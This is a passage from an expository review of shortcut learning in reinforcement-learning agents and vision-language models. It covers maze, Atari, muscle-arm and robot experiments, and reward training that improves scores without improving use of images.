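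Suppose that an agent uses only one channel, and goes for whatever looks most like the training line in that channel. A green line is invisible in the red channel, but in the green channel it looks exactly like the yellow line. We would then expect these choices:

| Channel used | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red line | Yellow gem | Red line |
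| Green | Yellow gem | Green line | Green line |

The agent that uses the green channel appears to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, though its rule is the same in both. A researcher who ran only one test would draw the wrong conclusion about what the agent had learned.

The first results didn't fit this pattern completely, because few agents chose the red line over the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was due to the background textures, whose colours are uneven across the three colour channels. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference, probably because they had learned to use both the red and green channels.

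If the channel explanation is right, agents that choose green over red should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). This is good support for the explanation, but almost half of the variation remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned the shape of the line as well as the colour.

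In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a *red* line on a black background, where only the red channel contains any information about the line. They expected all the agents to generalize the same way, but the agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers say they don't know why.

Pure colours like these are rare in photographs, so the channel explanation may not apply to agents that use real images. But it shows that a small detail can make two equally good agents use different information.

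### One agent in five hundred

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Again, the agents differed only in their seed, but a few behaved very differently from the rest.

Two agents did not prefer the white line from their training over a yellow line, which suggests that they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A fourth had no colour preference and could handle every pair of colours. Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable.

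The researchers searched a large table of results for oddities, and a table that size will contain some by chance. They say that one, an agent with slightly circular preferences, is probably a statistical accident. But the random choice of mazes can't explain a strong preference over 1,000 trials, because the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

Rare behaviour of this kind is easy to miss. If one training run in 512 produces it, ten runs have about a 2% chance of including an example. A researcher would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance, which is feasible in a tiny maze but not with a large model.

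### Watching the opponent in Pong

Differences in design or training can also lead agents with equal scores to use different cues, as the Breakout agents' differing attention to the bricks suggested. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 modified Atari games. They could not edit the games' code, so they changed values in the console's memory during play.

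One of these games tests a shortcut in Pong that Delfosse and colleagues had described earlier. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Saliency maps of PPO agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so someone looking at them would probably think the agents were watching the ball.

In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stands still while the ball moves towards the agent, so the opponent's paddle no longer shows the ball's height. The ball still moves as before, so an agent that follows the ball should do at least as well.

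Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games and, with no further training, on 32 variations of them. The agents had trained with sticky actions, which rules out a memorised list of moves. The table gives scores before and after five of the variations. Some PPO agents saw ordinary images, and others saw "binary masks", which show where the objects are but leave out the background and colours. IMPALA is another method that adjusts the policy directly, using experience from many copies of the game.

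| Game and change | PPO, images | PPO, masks | IMPALA | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, player turned red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

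In ordinary Pong, the two kinds of PPO agent scored 18 and 19. With the lazy enemy, the image-based agent lost badly, but the other still won comfortably. IMPALA, which had scored only 9 in the ordinary game, now scored 21 points more than the image-based PPO agent. DQN and two of its variants fell from 19 or 20 to −15 or below.

In Fishing Derby, two players compete to catch fish. DQN and i-DQN, a variant that learns several steps of its predictions at once, both scored 32. After the researchers swapped the fish on the two sides of the screen, DQN scored −90 and i-DQN scored 20. Both agents faced the same change, so the difficulty of the new game can't explain the difference in their scores.

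### Which agents lost least

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and calculate the change in performance as

PC = [(M_changed − R_changed) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|,

where M is the agent's score and R is the score of random play in the same version. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The image-based PPO agent therefore went from 38.6 points above random to 5.6 points above it, a loss of 85%. IMPALA lost about 10%.

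Agents called SCoBots had the smallest drop across all the variations, at 20%. They receive a description of the objects on the screen and choose actions with a decision tree. Like other object-based agents, they coped well with changes of colour, but their designers had largely removed colour from the input, so this doesn't show that they learned to ignore it. Object-based agents often failed too when a change affected how the game works. In Freeway, the score of the agent with masks fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped.

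IMPALA's average over the changed games remained above that of professional human players, but the agent lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games used to compare agents with people. An agent that starts far above human level can lose a lot and still look superhuman, so the average is weak evidence of which cues it uses. The IMPALA agents also required different software for the tests, which makes comparisons with the other agents slightly less direct.

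### What easier games rule out

If a change makes a task harder, an agent's lower score on it is not evidence of which cues the agent uses. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose changes that should make the games easier, or at least no harder, and checked them with human players.

The final data came from 128 people who each played one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the changed version for 15 minutes. Average human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, from 269 to 242, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, from 997 to 674, where the change was a new maze. So for most of the games, greater difficulty is a poor explanation for the agents' failures.

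The comparison between people and agents isn't quite even. People always played the changed version last, so they had more practice by then, although they may also have been more tired. They could also read on Freeway's information screen that the cars had stopped, a hint the agents didn't get. And because the people were beginners, their scores were already low and couldn't fall far. In Breakout, their score rose from 8 points to 10, while the image-based PPO agent's fell from 391 to 4. In Pong, this agent's score fell to about what the beginners scored in the ordinary game.

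Even a perfect human control would not rule out the objection that agents fail because the input is unfamiliar, since an easier game can still give the network inputs it was not trained on. Kangaroo is easier without monkeys and falling coconuts, but the agents had trained with both. Their scores of 0 might mean that they relied on the enemies as cues, or only that the unfamiliar screen disrupted their networks.

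Freeway is a reason to take this second possibility seriously. When the cars stopped in one arrangement, IMPALA scored 35 and M-DQN, another DQN variant, scored 0.4. In a second variation, "stop all cars edge", IMPALA scored 11 and M-DQN scored 40. Something about the particular images must matter as well as the cars' movement, because we would expect both arrangements to have a similar effect if the agents relied only on movement.

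The lazy enemy is better evidence because it breaks a specific link that researchers had already identified. But the scores don't show whether the agent's paddle ended up at the wrong height this shortcut predicts. Blüml and colleagues conclude more broadly that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The scores show that the agents are fragile in many games, but only some of the changes give a good indication of which shortcut is responsible.

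### How common the problem is

In the simple maze with black backgrounds, agents with equal scores often used different cues. If half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, two agents picked at random will disagree about half the time. Strong disagreements were probably less common than that, because many agents had no clear preference.

The Atari results don't give a comparable rate, since Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 changes for the human study partly because most agents did badly on them. In some cases, agents with similar scores also failed in the same way. In Boxing, five of the six image-based methods scored between 92 and 99 before the player turned red, and all six scored between −7 and −1 afterwards. These agents may well have relied on the same cue, or at least had the same weakness.

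Tests of the same algorithm can also give conflicting results. Beylier and colleagues found that recolouring the bricks in Breakout made DQN agents' performance collapse. But when Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN agent scored 144, up from 123 before the change. The two groups used different trained agents and may have used different colours, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflict.

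None of these researchers sampled tasks or cue changes at random, and most looked for cases where two cues would no longer coincide. Their results show that agents with equal scores can differ greatly in the cues they use, but not how often this happens in tasks not designed to reveal it. The variation between seeds is also largely unmeasured outside small environments, where training hundreds of agents takes little compute.

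## Do harder tasks and lower scores go with better use of visual cues?

An agent can often solve an easy task without using the visual cue. A harder version may rule out those solutions, so a designer might expect agents trained on it to use the cue better, even if they score lower. In the two-button example, the imperfect agent that relied on the light scored 0.8, while "go left" scored 1.0 without using it. The muscle-driven arm experiment comes closest to testing this expectation on trained agents.

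### An arm and four coloured buttons

Beylier and colleagues used a simulated arm with 26 muscles and five joints. Each episode has ten trials. In each trial, the agent has four seconds to press the button whose colour appears on the display, and it must press with enough force. The agent receives camera images and proprioception (information about its own body, such as joint angles, velocities and forces).

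When the buttons stayed in fixed places, the agents learned the task well, but more of their saliency fell on proprioception than on the image. When the same arm used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car, more fell on the image. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the button-pressing agents had acquired something like muscle memory. The agents would need the display to know which colour to press, but could then move the arm to a remembered place without seeing the button.

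Beylier and colleagues suspected that agents trained with fixed buttons had overfitted to a redundant input. To test this, they trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres during training. After 50 million steps, the agents with fixed buttons scored 76.4 ± 0.25 and those with moving buttons scored −4.5 ± 12.0, but the agents with moving buttons had a larger share of their saliency on the buttons. The researchers take this as support for their suspicion.

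A little arithmetic shows why the sight of the buttons could be redundant. Let b be the position of the button with the displayed colour, and h the position of the fingertip. The arm has to move by

b − h.

Proprioception gives the arm's position, h. If the buttons never move, the target button's position, b, is one of four constants that the network can store in its weights, and the display shows which one to use. If the buttons shift by a random amount ε, the arm has to move by b + ε − h. Neither the display nor proprioception gives ε, so the agent has to see the buttons or feel for them.

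So an agent with fixed buttons *can* do without seeing them. Whether these agents actually did is harder to establish.

### What the button experiment leaves open

The two scores come from different tasks, so the gap between them mainly shows that moving buttons are harder to press. It doesn't show that the agents with fixed buttons made poor use of vision. Moving the buttons in front of an agent that trained with fixed ones would test this directly, but Beylier and colleagues report no such trial.

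The difference in saliency is statistically clear but imprecise. Beylier and colleagues report p = 0.009 and Cohen's d = −1.31, which means that the group averages were 1.31 standard deviations apart. They describe the test as a paired t-test, which would match each agent with a particular partner in the other group. However, their figures fit an independent test, which treats the agents as two separate groups. For ten agents per group, the independent test gives

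t = 1.31 × √(10/2) = 2.93,

which corresponds to p = 0.009 with 18 degrees of freedom. A paired test with the same d would give t = 4.14 and a p-value of about 0.0025. The label is probably a slip, and the independent test suits agents that trained separately. With only 20 agents, though, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 standard deviations.

Beylier and colleagues repeated the comparison with gradient saliency. The average difference was in the same direction, but they call the test inconclusive and report only that p was above 0.01. They did not try perturbation saliency, their most independent alternative, on this task because the agents take several days to train.

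Even if the difference in saliency were certain, it would not show that the agents with moving buttons used the buttons successfully. The Ms. Pac-Man agents mentioned earlier also had high saliency on a ghost just before they ran into it. Judging how badly the arm failed requires knowing the scale of the reward. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, studied rewards for the same task and typically gave 8 points for a correct press, minus small penalties for effort and for distance from the button. Ten correct presses would then earn 80 points before penalties. If Beylier and colleagues used a similar reward, 76.4 is nearly perfect, while −4.5 means that the penalties exceeded whatever the agents earned from presses.

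A score that low can also have causes unrelated to vision. In Selder and colleagues' experiments, agents that received points only for correct presses learned to reach the green button but moved aimlessly for the other three colours. Agents that received points only for getting close, with or without a penalty for effort, tended to hit the buttons from the side, which didn't count. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025) lists moving towards the right button without pressing it among the typical failures.

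These failures make it misleading to rank the agents by score. An agent that always presses green succeeds in about 25% of trials without using the display, while one that finds the correct button every time but hits it sideways never succeeds.

Moving the buttons may also have made the task harder in ways that better vision wouldn't fix. *MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) says that a success rate that stalls at 70% in this kind of simulation may be due to unreachable targets, a badly specified reward or too little training. The button experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that moving the buttons changes where saliency falls, but weak evidence about which agents could use what they saw.

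### Black targets on a black background

Changing how bright things look, like making tasks harder, can separate training scores from the use of cues. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and trained 247 agents with the same kind of simulated arm, each with a different combination of brightness levels. In the pointing task, the agent had to hold its fingertip inside a target that appeared at a random place in a 30-by-30-centimetre square. In the tracking task, it had to follow a moving target for ten seconds.

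The images were greyscale, with a luminance of 0 for black and 1 for white. The target and the arm always had the same luminance, and the researchers set the background's luminance separately. After training, they tested each agent with luminances it had not seen.

Agents trained with a black target on a black background had the best scores in both tasks but were the least robust. In pointing, even a minor change in luminance made them fail. Other agents coped best with new luminances when the order from dark to light stayed the same. For example, an agent trained with objects darker than the background did better when they were still darker, even if the exact values had changed. The tests changed only the luminance, so they are direct evidence that the agents relied on whether the objects or the background was darker.

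Selder and colleagues suggest that the fragile agents with black backgrounds may have learned to treat any pixel above zero as an object and any pixel at zero as background. This rule would fail once the background turned grey. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't obviously fit the case with the best score. If the target is black too, its pixels should also be zero, so the rule would treat it as background.

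With a black target on a black background, the image is blank if the renderer paints everything pure black. The agent must then find a randomly placed target without vision, perhaps by sweeping its finger around until some other input changes. If lighting effects instead leave a faint trace of the target, a network could easily learn to detect that trace against perfect black but fail to detect it against any other background, which would explain both the high score and the fragility.

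The faint trace seems more likely, because pointing scores were generally highest when target and background had similar luminances. Something other than nominal luminance must have made those targets visible as well. Either the pixel values or a blind baseline like the one in Procgen would settle the question.

Other runs included a distractor with the same shape as the target. When the distractor stood still, pointing success fell as its luminance got closer to the target's, as expected, since luminance was then the only way to tell them apart. When the distractor moved, its luminance made almost no difference to pointing success. Agents with moving distractors also coped somewhat better with new luminances, though they still failed if the target's luminance changed too much.

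Selder and colleagues conclude that motion gives the agent a second cue and so reduces its dependence on luminance. However, pointing agents with static distractors received a single frame, while those with moving distractors received a 0.1-second sequence, so their inputs also differed. The tracking results are harder to explain by motion. A tracking target always moves, so motion alone should distinguish it from a static distractor, but contrast mattered more with a static distractor than with one that mirrored the target's movement.

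The poor robustness of agents with static distractors isn't necessarily a fault either. If only luminance identifies the target, an agent has to depend on it, and a test that changes the luminance removes the information the agent needs.

For most of the 247 combinations, the researchers also trained only one agent, because each run took about 12 hours. They repeated only the first pointing runs, with three seeds, and stopped repeating runs when they found little variation. But agents with similar scores can still use cues differently, as the maze agents did.

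For these agents, a high training score was a poor predictor of robustness. But the study gives little support to the idea that harder tasks help. The static distractor made the tasks harder and the agents more dependent on particular luminances. The agents became less dependent on them with the moving distractor, which supplied more information.

### Larger and faster balls in Pong

Beylier and colleagues also varied the difficulty of their own Pong game by changing the size and speed of the objects. They trained three agents for each version and analysed only the versions that the agents learned.

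Agents learned the game in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million when the ball was twice as large and the paddles stayed the same. They needed about 5 million when every object was smaller. So the larger ball made the game easier, but it received more attention than the normal ball.

Much of that extra attention was present before training began, so it must come partly from how LRP responds to large objects. The changes during training are more informative. Attention to the paddles fell in the large-ball version but rose slightly in the normal game. Beylier and colleagues think this suggests that agents relied more on tracking the ball when it was large.

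Changing speed is a cleaner test because it doesn't change how the objects look, although the agent sees four frames at once and a faster ball moves further between them. When the researchers made the ball faster but not the paddles, agents needed about 4 million steps. Their attention to their own paddle rose until it exceeded their attention to the opponent's. Beylier and colleagues attribute this to greater difficulty, since a faster ball leaves less room for error.

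Alternatively, the agents may have paid relatively less attention to the opponent because its paddle had stopped being a good substitute for the ball, whether or not the game was harder. In the normal game, as in Atari Pong, an agent can use the opponent's paddle in place of the ball. The paddles and the ball normally move up or down at the same speed, 2 pixels per frame. If the opponent's paddle is limited to that speed, it can't keep up with a faster ball and no longer reliably shows the ball's height.

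The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because both predict the same change in attention. The researchers also didn't test whether the agents' behaviour depended on either paddle.

### Why a redundant cue goes unlearned

Psychologists found long ago that animals often fail to learn about a cue that adds no new information. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then starts to sound whenever the light comes on, the rat learns little about the tone. This effect is called blocking. If the light and the tone occur together from the start, the rat usually learns less about each than it would if that cue occurred alone, an effect called overshadowing.

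The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of animal learning, explains both effects with one formula. After each trial, the strength Vᵢ of the association between cue i and the food changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − V_total),

where αᵢ is the salience of the cue, β is a learning rate, λ is the greatest strength that the food can support, and V_total is the combined strength of all the cues present. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which measures how surprising the food is.

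Let λ be 1. In blocking, the light has already reached a strength of 1 when the tone first appears, so the error is zero and the tone gains nothing. In overshadowing, both cues gain strength until they add up to 1. If they are equally salient, each ends at 0.5. If the light is four times as salient, it ends at 0.8 and the tone at 0.2.

The simulations in *PALMS* (2026) produced strong blocking even when the blocked cue was more salient. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) describes both effects in a neural network.

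Blocking depends on the learning rule. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) compares a rule that corrects errors with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens an association whenever the cue and the outcome occur together. The Hebbian rule produces no blocking at all, because it ignores whether the outcome was already expected. For the error-correcting rule with a learning rate α, we can work out that n earlier trials with the first cue reduce learning about the second by the fraction

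1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 0.3 and n = 8, this is 94%.

Common methods of reinforcement learning also correct errors. In a simple policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, the network's weights θ change in proportion to

(R − V) ∇ log π(a|o),

where R is the return the agent received, V is the return it expected, and the last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The agent that has learned to go left for a lit button receives 1 and expects 1. R − V is therefore zero, and nothing in the reward pushes the agent to learn about the light.

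*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a similar effect in classifiers. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and let z be its score in favour of the right one. With the usual loss, the gradient from each example is proportional to 1/(1 + eᶻ), which is 0.5 at z = 0 and about 0.007 at z = 5. A feature that quickly raises z to 5 therefore leaves about one seventy-fifth of the original learning signal for every other feature.

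*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a small network that classified points on a plane. In one arrangement of the points, the network needed both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was enough to classify them, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting made no difference.

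Whole input channels can compete in this way too. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that, for each class, a simplified network with two input channels quickly learns the features of one channel and barely learns those of the other, and that the random initial weights help determine which channel's features it learns. This could be one reason why agents that differ only in their seeds rely on different cues. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) summarises the effect by saying that networks favour whichever channel reduces the loss fastest.

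Proprioception competes strongly with vision in the button task because it is a fairly short list of numbers that directly describe the arm, while the network has to extract the buttons from an image. Both channels are present from the start, so this resembles overshadowing more than blocking. Overshadowing would also fit the result that the buttons received some attention even when they never moved. But the proofs are for simple classifiers, and Beylier and colleagues did not report how much learning signal each channel received, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

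### Robots without proprioception

If a robot relies on proprioception instead of vision, removing proprioception should make it use vision more. Several recent studies have tried this. The two with the clearest tests trained robots by imitation, in which a robot learns to copy the actions in human or scripted demonstrations and receives no reward.

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to put a pen into a pen holder. The table was 80 centimetres high in every demonstration. They then tested the robot 30 times at each of three table heights.

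| Input | 80 cm, as in training | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and proprioception | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the height reading adjusted | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Camera only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Camera only, wider view | 30 | 30 | 29 |

At the training height, all four versions succeeded every time, so the ordinary score didn't distinguish between them. At other heights, the version with unaltered proprioception failed every time. In the second row, the researchers shifted the robot's reading of its own height to compensate for the change in table height, and the same kind of policy succeeded in every trial. This is good evidence that the failures came from the proprioceptive input rather than an inability to do the task.

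Zhao and colleagues ran a test like the one missing from the button experiment. They kept the pen holder in the same place in all the demonstrations, then moved it by 5 or 10 centimetres. With proprioception, the robot never succeeded. Without it, the success rate was 27% with a normal wrist camera and 58% with two wide-angle ones. The robot with proprioception seems to have relied little on seeing the holder, although the success rate alone can't show that it reached for the old position.

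Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, looked for the point in a task at which a policy that uses both vision and proprioception underuses vision. They had a vision-only policy perform an assembly task, but for ten time steps they replaced its actions with those of a policy that also used proprioception. The replacement had little effect while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably lowered the success rate when the arm had to locate an object and change its movement.

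Their remedy was to keep proprioception but weaken its training updates at those moments, so that the policy could learn more from vision. Across eight simulated tasks, success rates averaged about 73% with vision alone, 63% with both inputs and 81% with both inputs and weaker updates. Proprioception was therefore useful, but it did harm when it dominated training. This fits the account of competition between channels well, but the policies learned from errors in copying demonstrations rather than from reward. Reward may produce the same competition, though neither study shows this.

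Other studies found that robots need proprioception. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), success without it was 18.2% on a set of tasks with different target objects and 2.0% on a set of long tasks. When the researchers restarted the failed attempts from just before or during the grasp, the policy with proprioception succeeded on more than 90% of them, and the policy without it succeeded on 5.6%. Removing vision left basic reaching intact in the tasks with different target objects because the layout was always the same, so the robot could reach for a remembered place, as it could with the fixed buttons.

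Proprioception can replace the sight of the robot's own arm but not the sight of an object that may be anywhere. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) reports a test of this on two large robot policies with cameras on the wrist and elsewhere. When the researchers removed the robot from the images, proprioception improved success. When they removed the objects from the wrist camera's view, success was 2.7% for one policy and 0% for the other, with or without proprioception. In the formula for the button task, proprioception can supply h but not an unknown b.

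This helps explain why *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) calls the literature unclear. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) also finds evidence on both sides, drawn from different models, data and test procedures. Some of the disagreement may reflect whether the objects moved between training and test. If they don't move, proprioception can only help the score, and nobody will notice that the robot has stopped using visual cues.

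### Difficulty or redundancy

Moving the buttons made the task harder and also made it necessary for agents to see the buttons. The evidence suggests that the second change matters more.

Agents can learn to use a cue better without scoring low in training, most clearly when the cue becomes necessary but the training score hardly changes. In CoinRun, the larger network did far better on new levels after training on more levels, and agents ran past the coin less often after the coin was moved in a few training levels. Neither change to the training levels has much effect on the training score. Zhao and colleagues' robots succeeded in every trial at the training height, with or without proprioception.

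A task can get harder without giving the agent much more reason to learn a visual cue, because the cue may still be redundant. If the arm had weaker muscles or the buttons needed a firmer press, scores would fall, but the buttons would still be in the same four places, so an agent could still press them without seeing them.

Some kinds of difficulty change how useful a visual cue is. If the arm's joint readings were noisy, for example, the image would help the agent work out where its hand was. Difficulty of this kind may improve the agent's use of vision, but it would do so by making the image less redundant.

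A low score alone doesn't indicate better cue use, as DQN's fragility in Breakout showed. An agent may score poorly because it is learning the right cue slowly, depends on the wrong one, or hasn't learned anything.

Psychologists make a related distinction between performance, what a learner can do during practice, and learning, what lasts or carries over to new situations. People who practise several skills in mixed order often do worse during practice but better on a later test than people who practise one skill at a time. Other difficulties make practice worse without improving learning. This is only an analogy, because explanations of the human effect involve memory and forgetting, and the agents here fail for other reasons.

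To separate the two factors, researchers would need a third group of arms, with buttons that stay in place but are harder to press. If this group's scores fell as far as those of the group with moving buttons, but its attention to the buttons stayed low, difficulty alone would not explain the result well.

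## Does the gap persist in vision-language models trained with reward?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks in games and simulators. Vision-language models, which process text and images together, are much larger. They also learn from huge collections of images and text before reward training begins, so they can already recognise objects and read labels. Reward training could teach them to use these abilities better, or to earn reward without using them.

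### How text alone can earn the reward

Researchers often train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward if they match, usually with a smaller or equal reward for following the required format. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average. In its simplest form, the learning signal for answer i is

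Âᵢ = rᵢ − (1/G) Σⱼ rⱼ,

where r is the reward and G is the number of answers. If one answer out of five is correct, it gets +0.8 and each of the others gets −0.2. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every signal is zero.

Like the formula for the return, this one doesn't include the image. Suppose a question about a diagram has four options and the model picks one at random, so it is right with probability p = 0.25. Five such answers will include both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, or 76%. Rewarding random guesses wouldn't push the model in any consistent direction. But if the wording of the question or the usual size of the answers makes some guesses more likely to be right, the reward strengthens the model's tendency to make them.

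### Training on grey images

*Same Reward, Different Skills* measures how much of the improvement comes from images. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights, on geometry problems with diagrams. In some runs, they replaced every training image with a plain grey one, a caption or nothing. Before training, the model answered 17.5% of the test problems correctly with images and 6.8% without. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

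| Training input besides the question | Gain with real test images | Gain without test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Grey image | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training with grey images produced about half of the full gain, and 78% of it in a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that training with blank images raised accuracy. *Magistral* (2025) reports that reward training on text alone raised scores on several image benchmarks.

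These models do use images. The last column of the table shows that most of the gain vanishes without test images, even for the model trained on grey images. Reward training didn't teach that model how to read images, but the model may have learned to reason better about what it could already recognise. Learning the answer format explains little of the gain, because grey training still produced 51% of the full gain on problems where the original model had already given a readable answer.

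Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, looked more closely at where such gains come from. They wrote four versions of each of 1,000 physics problems, moving the information step by step from the text into the image. They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on other physics problems with either normal or black images, and tested it with normal images.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | All information in text | All information in image | Gap |
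|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| Normal training images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
| Black training images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

The model trained on black images did slightly better on both versions. The gap grew, but accuracy also roughly doubled, and a gap in percentage points tends to grow with accuracy. As a share of text accuracy, image accuracy fell from 65% to 59% after training with normal images and to 62% with black ones. So reward training made the model better at physics without noticeably improving its ability to extract physics information from an image.

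When Xiang and colleagues also deleted words from the training problems, the gains from black images shrank. On MathVerse, a benchmark of visual maths problems, the gain was about 27 points with a quarter of the text deleted and almost zero with all of it deleted. This is good evidence that the gains came from the remaining text. But the result doesn't hold equally everywhere, since normal images clearly beat black ones for the same model on two physics benchmarks.

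Larger commercial models also lost accuracy when the information moved into the image. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.4% to 53.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.0% to 66.5%, although Xiang and colleagues tested Gemini on a smaller set. High-school students scored 54% and 56%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, and the final version also requires models to read handwriting.

### Losing a visual skill while the score holds up

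*Same Reward, Different Skills* also reports two longer runs on real images. Over 400 steps, test accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44% in one run and 45% in the other. The model's score for finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41% in both runs.

The researchers tested this skill with pairs of plots. Both plots in a pair come with the same question, but the point is in a different place, and the pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A model that ignores the plot gives the same answer twice, so it always scores zero. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) similarly measures how often a model's answer about a video stays the same after a change that should alter it.

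The loss may depend on the details of training. These two runs also changed the vision encoder (the part of the model that turns an image into numbers), which had stayed fixed in the grey-image experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary geometry problems improved by 3.5 points on the same test.

*Perception-R1* (2025) counted perception mistakes on 50 problems before and after training and concluded that rewarding only the final answer does not improve perception. For one model, the result changed on six problems, five in one direction and one in the other, which gives p = 0.22. All six would have had to change in the same direction to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

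### Tasks that require the image

Reward can teach a model to use images better if it can't succeed at the task without them. In another experiment in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, the model had to answer questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The text doesn't name the point, and the answer changes from plot to plot. After 100 steps of training on plots with 8 or 12 points, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a 30-step comparison with four seeds, training on grey images produced essentially no gain.

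The researchers then kept the real images but added a caption containing the answer to each training question. The model still earned almost the maximum training reward for correct answers. But when tested on images alone, it had gained 12 points, compared with 32 points when trained without the captions. As in the two-button problem, but in a much larger network, a redundant cue earned the same reward and left the model less skilled at using the intended one. The training reward also stopped being informative early, passing 97% of the maximum by step 13, while accuracy on harder plots rose until step 75.

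These plots are artificial, and the experiments used one family of models. In *RewardMap*, Feng, Tuo and colleagues (2025) used transit maps, a more natural case. Rewarding a model for planning routes raised its planning accuracy on short questions from 13.3% to 26.2%, but its accuracy on simpler map-reading questions stayed at about 44%. Rewarding map reading as well raised map-reading accuracy to 67.6%. A model that first learned map reading by imitating correct answers, and then learned planning from reward, reached 60.5%.

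So rewarding the visual skill directly worked better than imitation here. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that reward training with images made models more consistent when diagrams changed, whereas imitation training with images made them less consistent. It also found that imitation training on *text alone* improved perception, partly because models learned to go back and correct their first reading of an image. Better perception after training therefore doesn't prove that models learned it from the training images.

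### Rewarding the model for looking

Instead of redesigning the task, some researchers add a reward for looking in the right place. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards the share of saliency that falls inside a box drawn by a person:

alignment = (saliency inside the box) / (saliency over the whole image).

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, argue that a fixed box restricts how the model can reason. Their method, Self-Saliency, finds the objects that the model mentions in each step of its written reasoning and rewards it for attending to those. Attention here means the weights that two selected parts of the transformer, called attention heads, give to patches of the image. The score for a step is

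φ = (average attention on the mentioned objects) / (highest attention on any patch).

They trained Qwen3-VL-8B this way and averaged its scores over 25 benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 |
| After imitation training | 62.7 |
| Reward without the attention term | 63.5 |
| *Saliency-R1*, retrained for comparison | 63.6 |
| Self-Saliency | 64.3 |

The attention term therefore added 0.8 points. Self-Saliency had the best score on nine benchmarks. On HallusionBench, which tests for illusions and invented details, it scored 55.7, compared with 57.1 without the attention term and 63.2 for the original model. Rewarding attention to the centre of the image, or to objects named in the question, did not improve on the ordinary reward, so the choice of target seems to matter, though the benefit is small.

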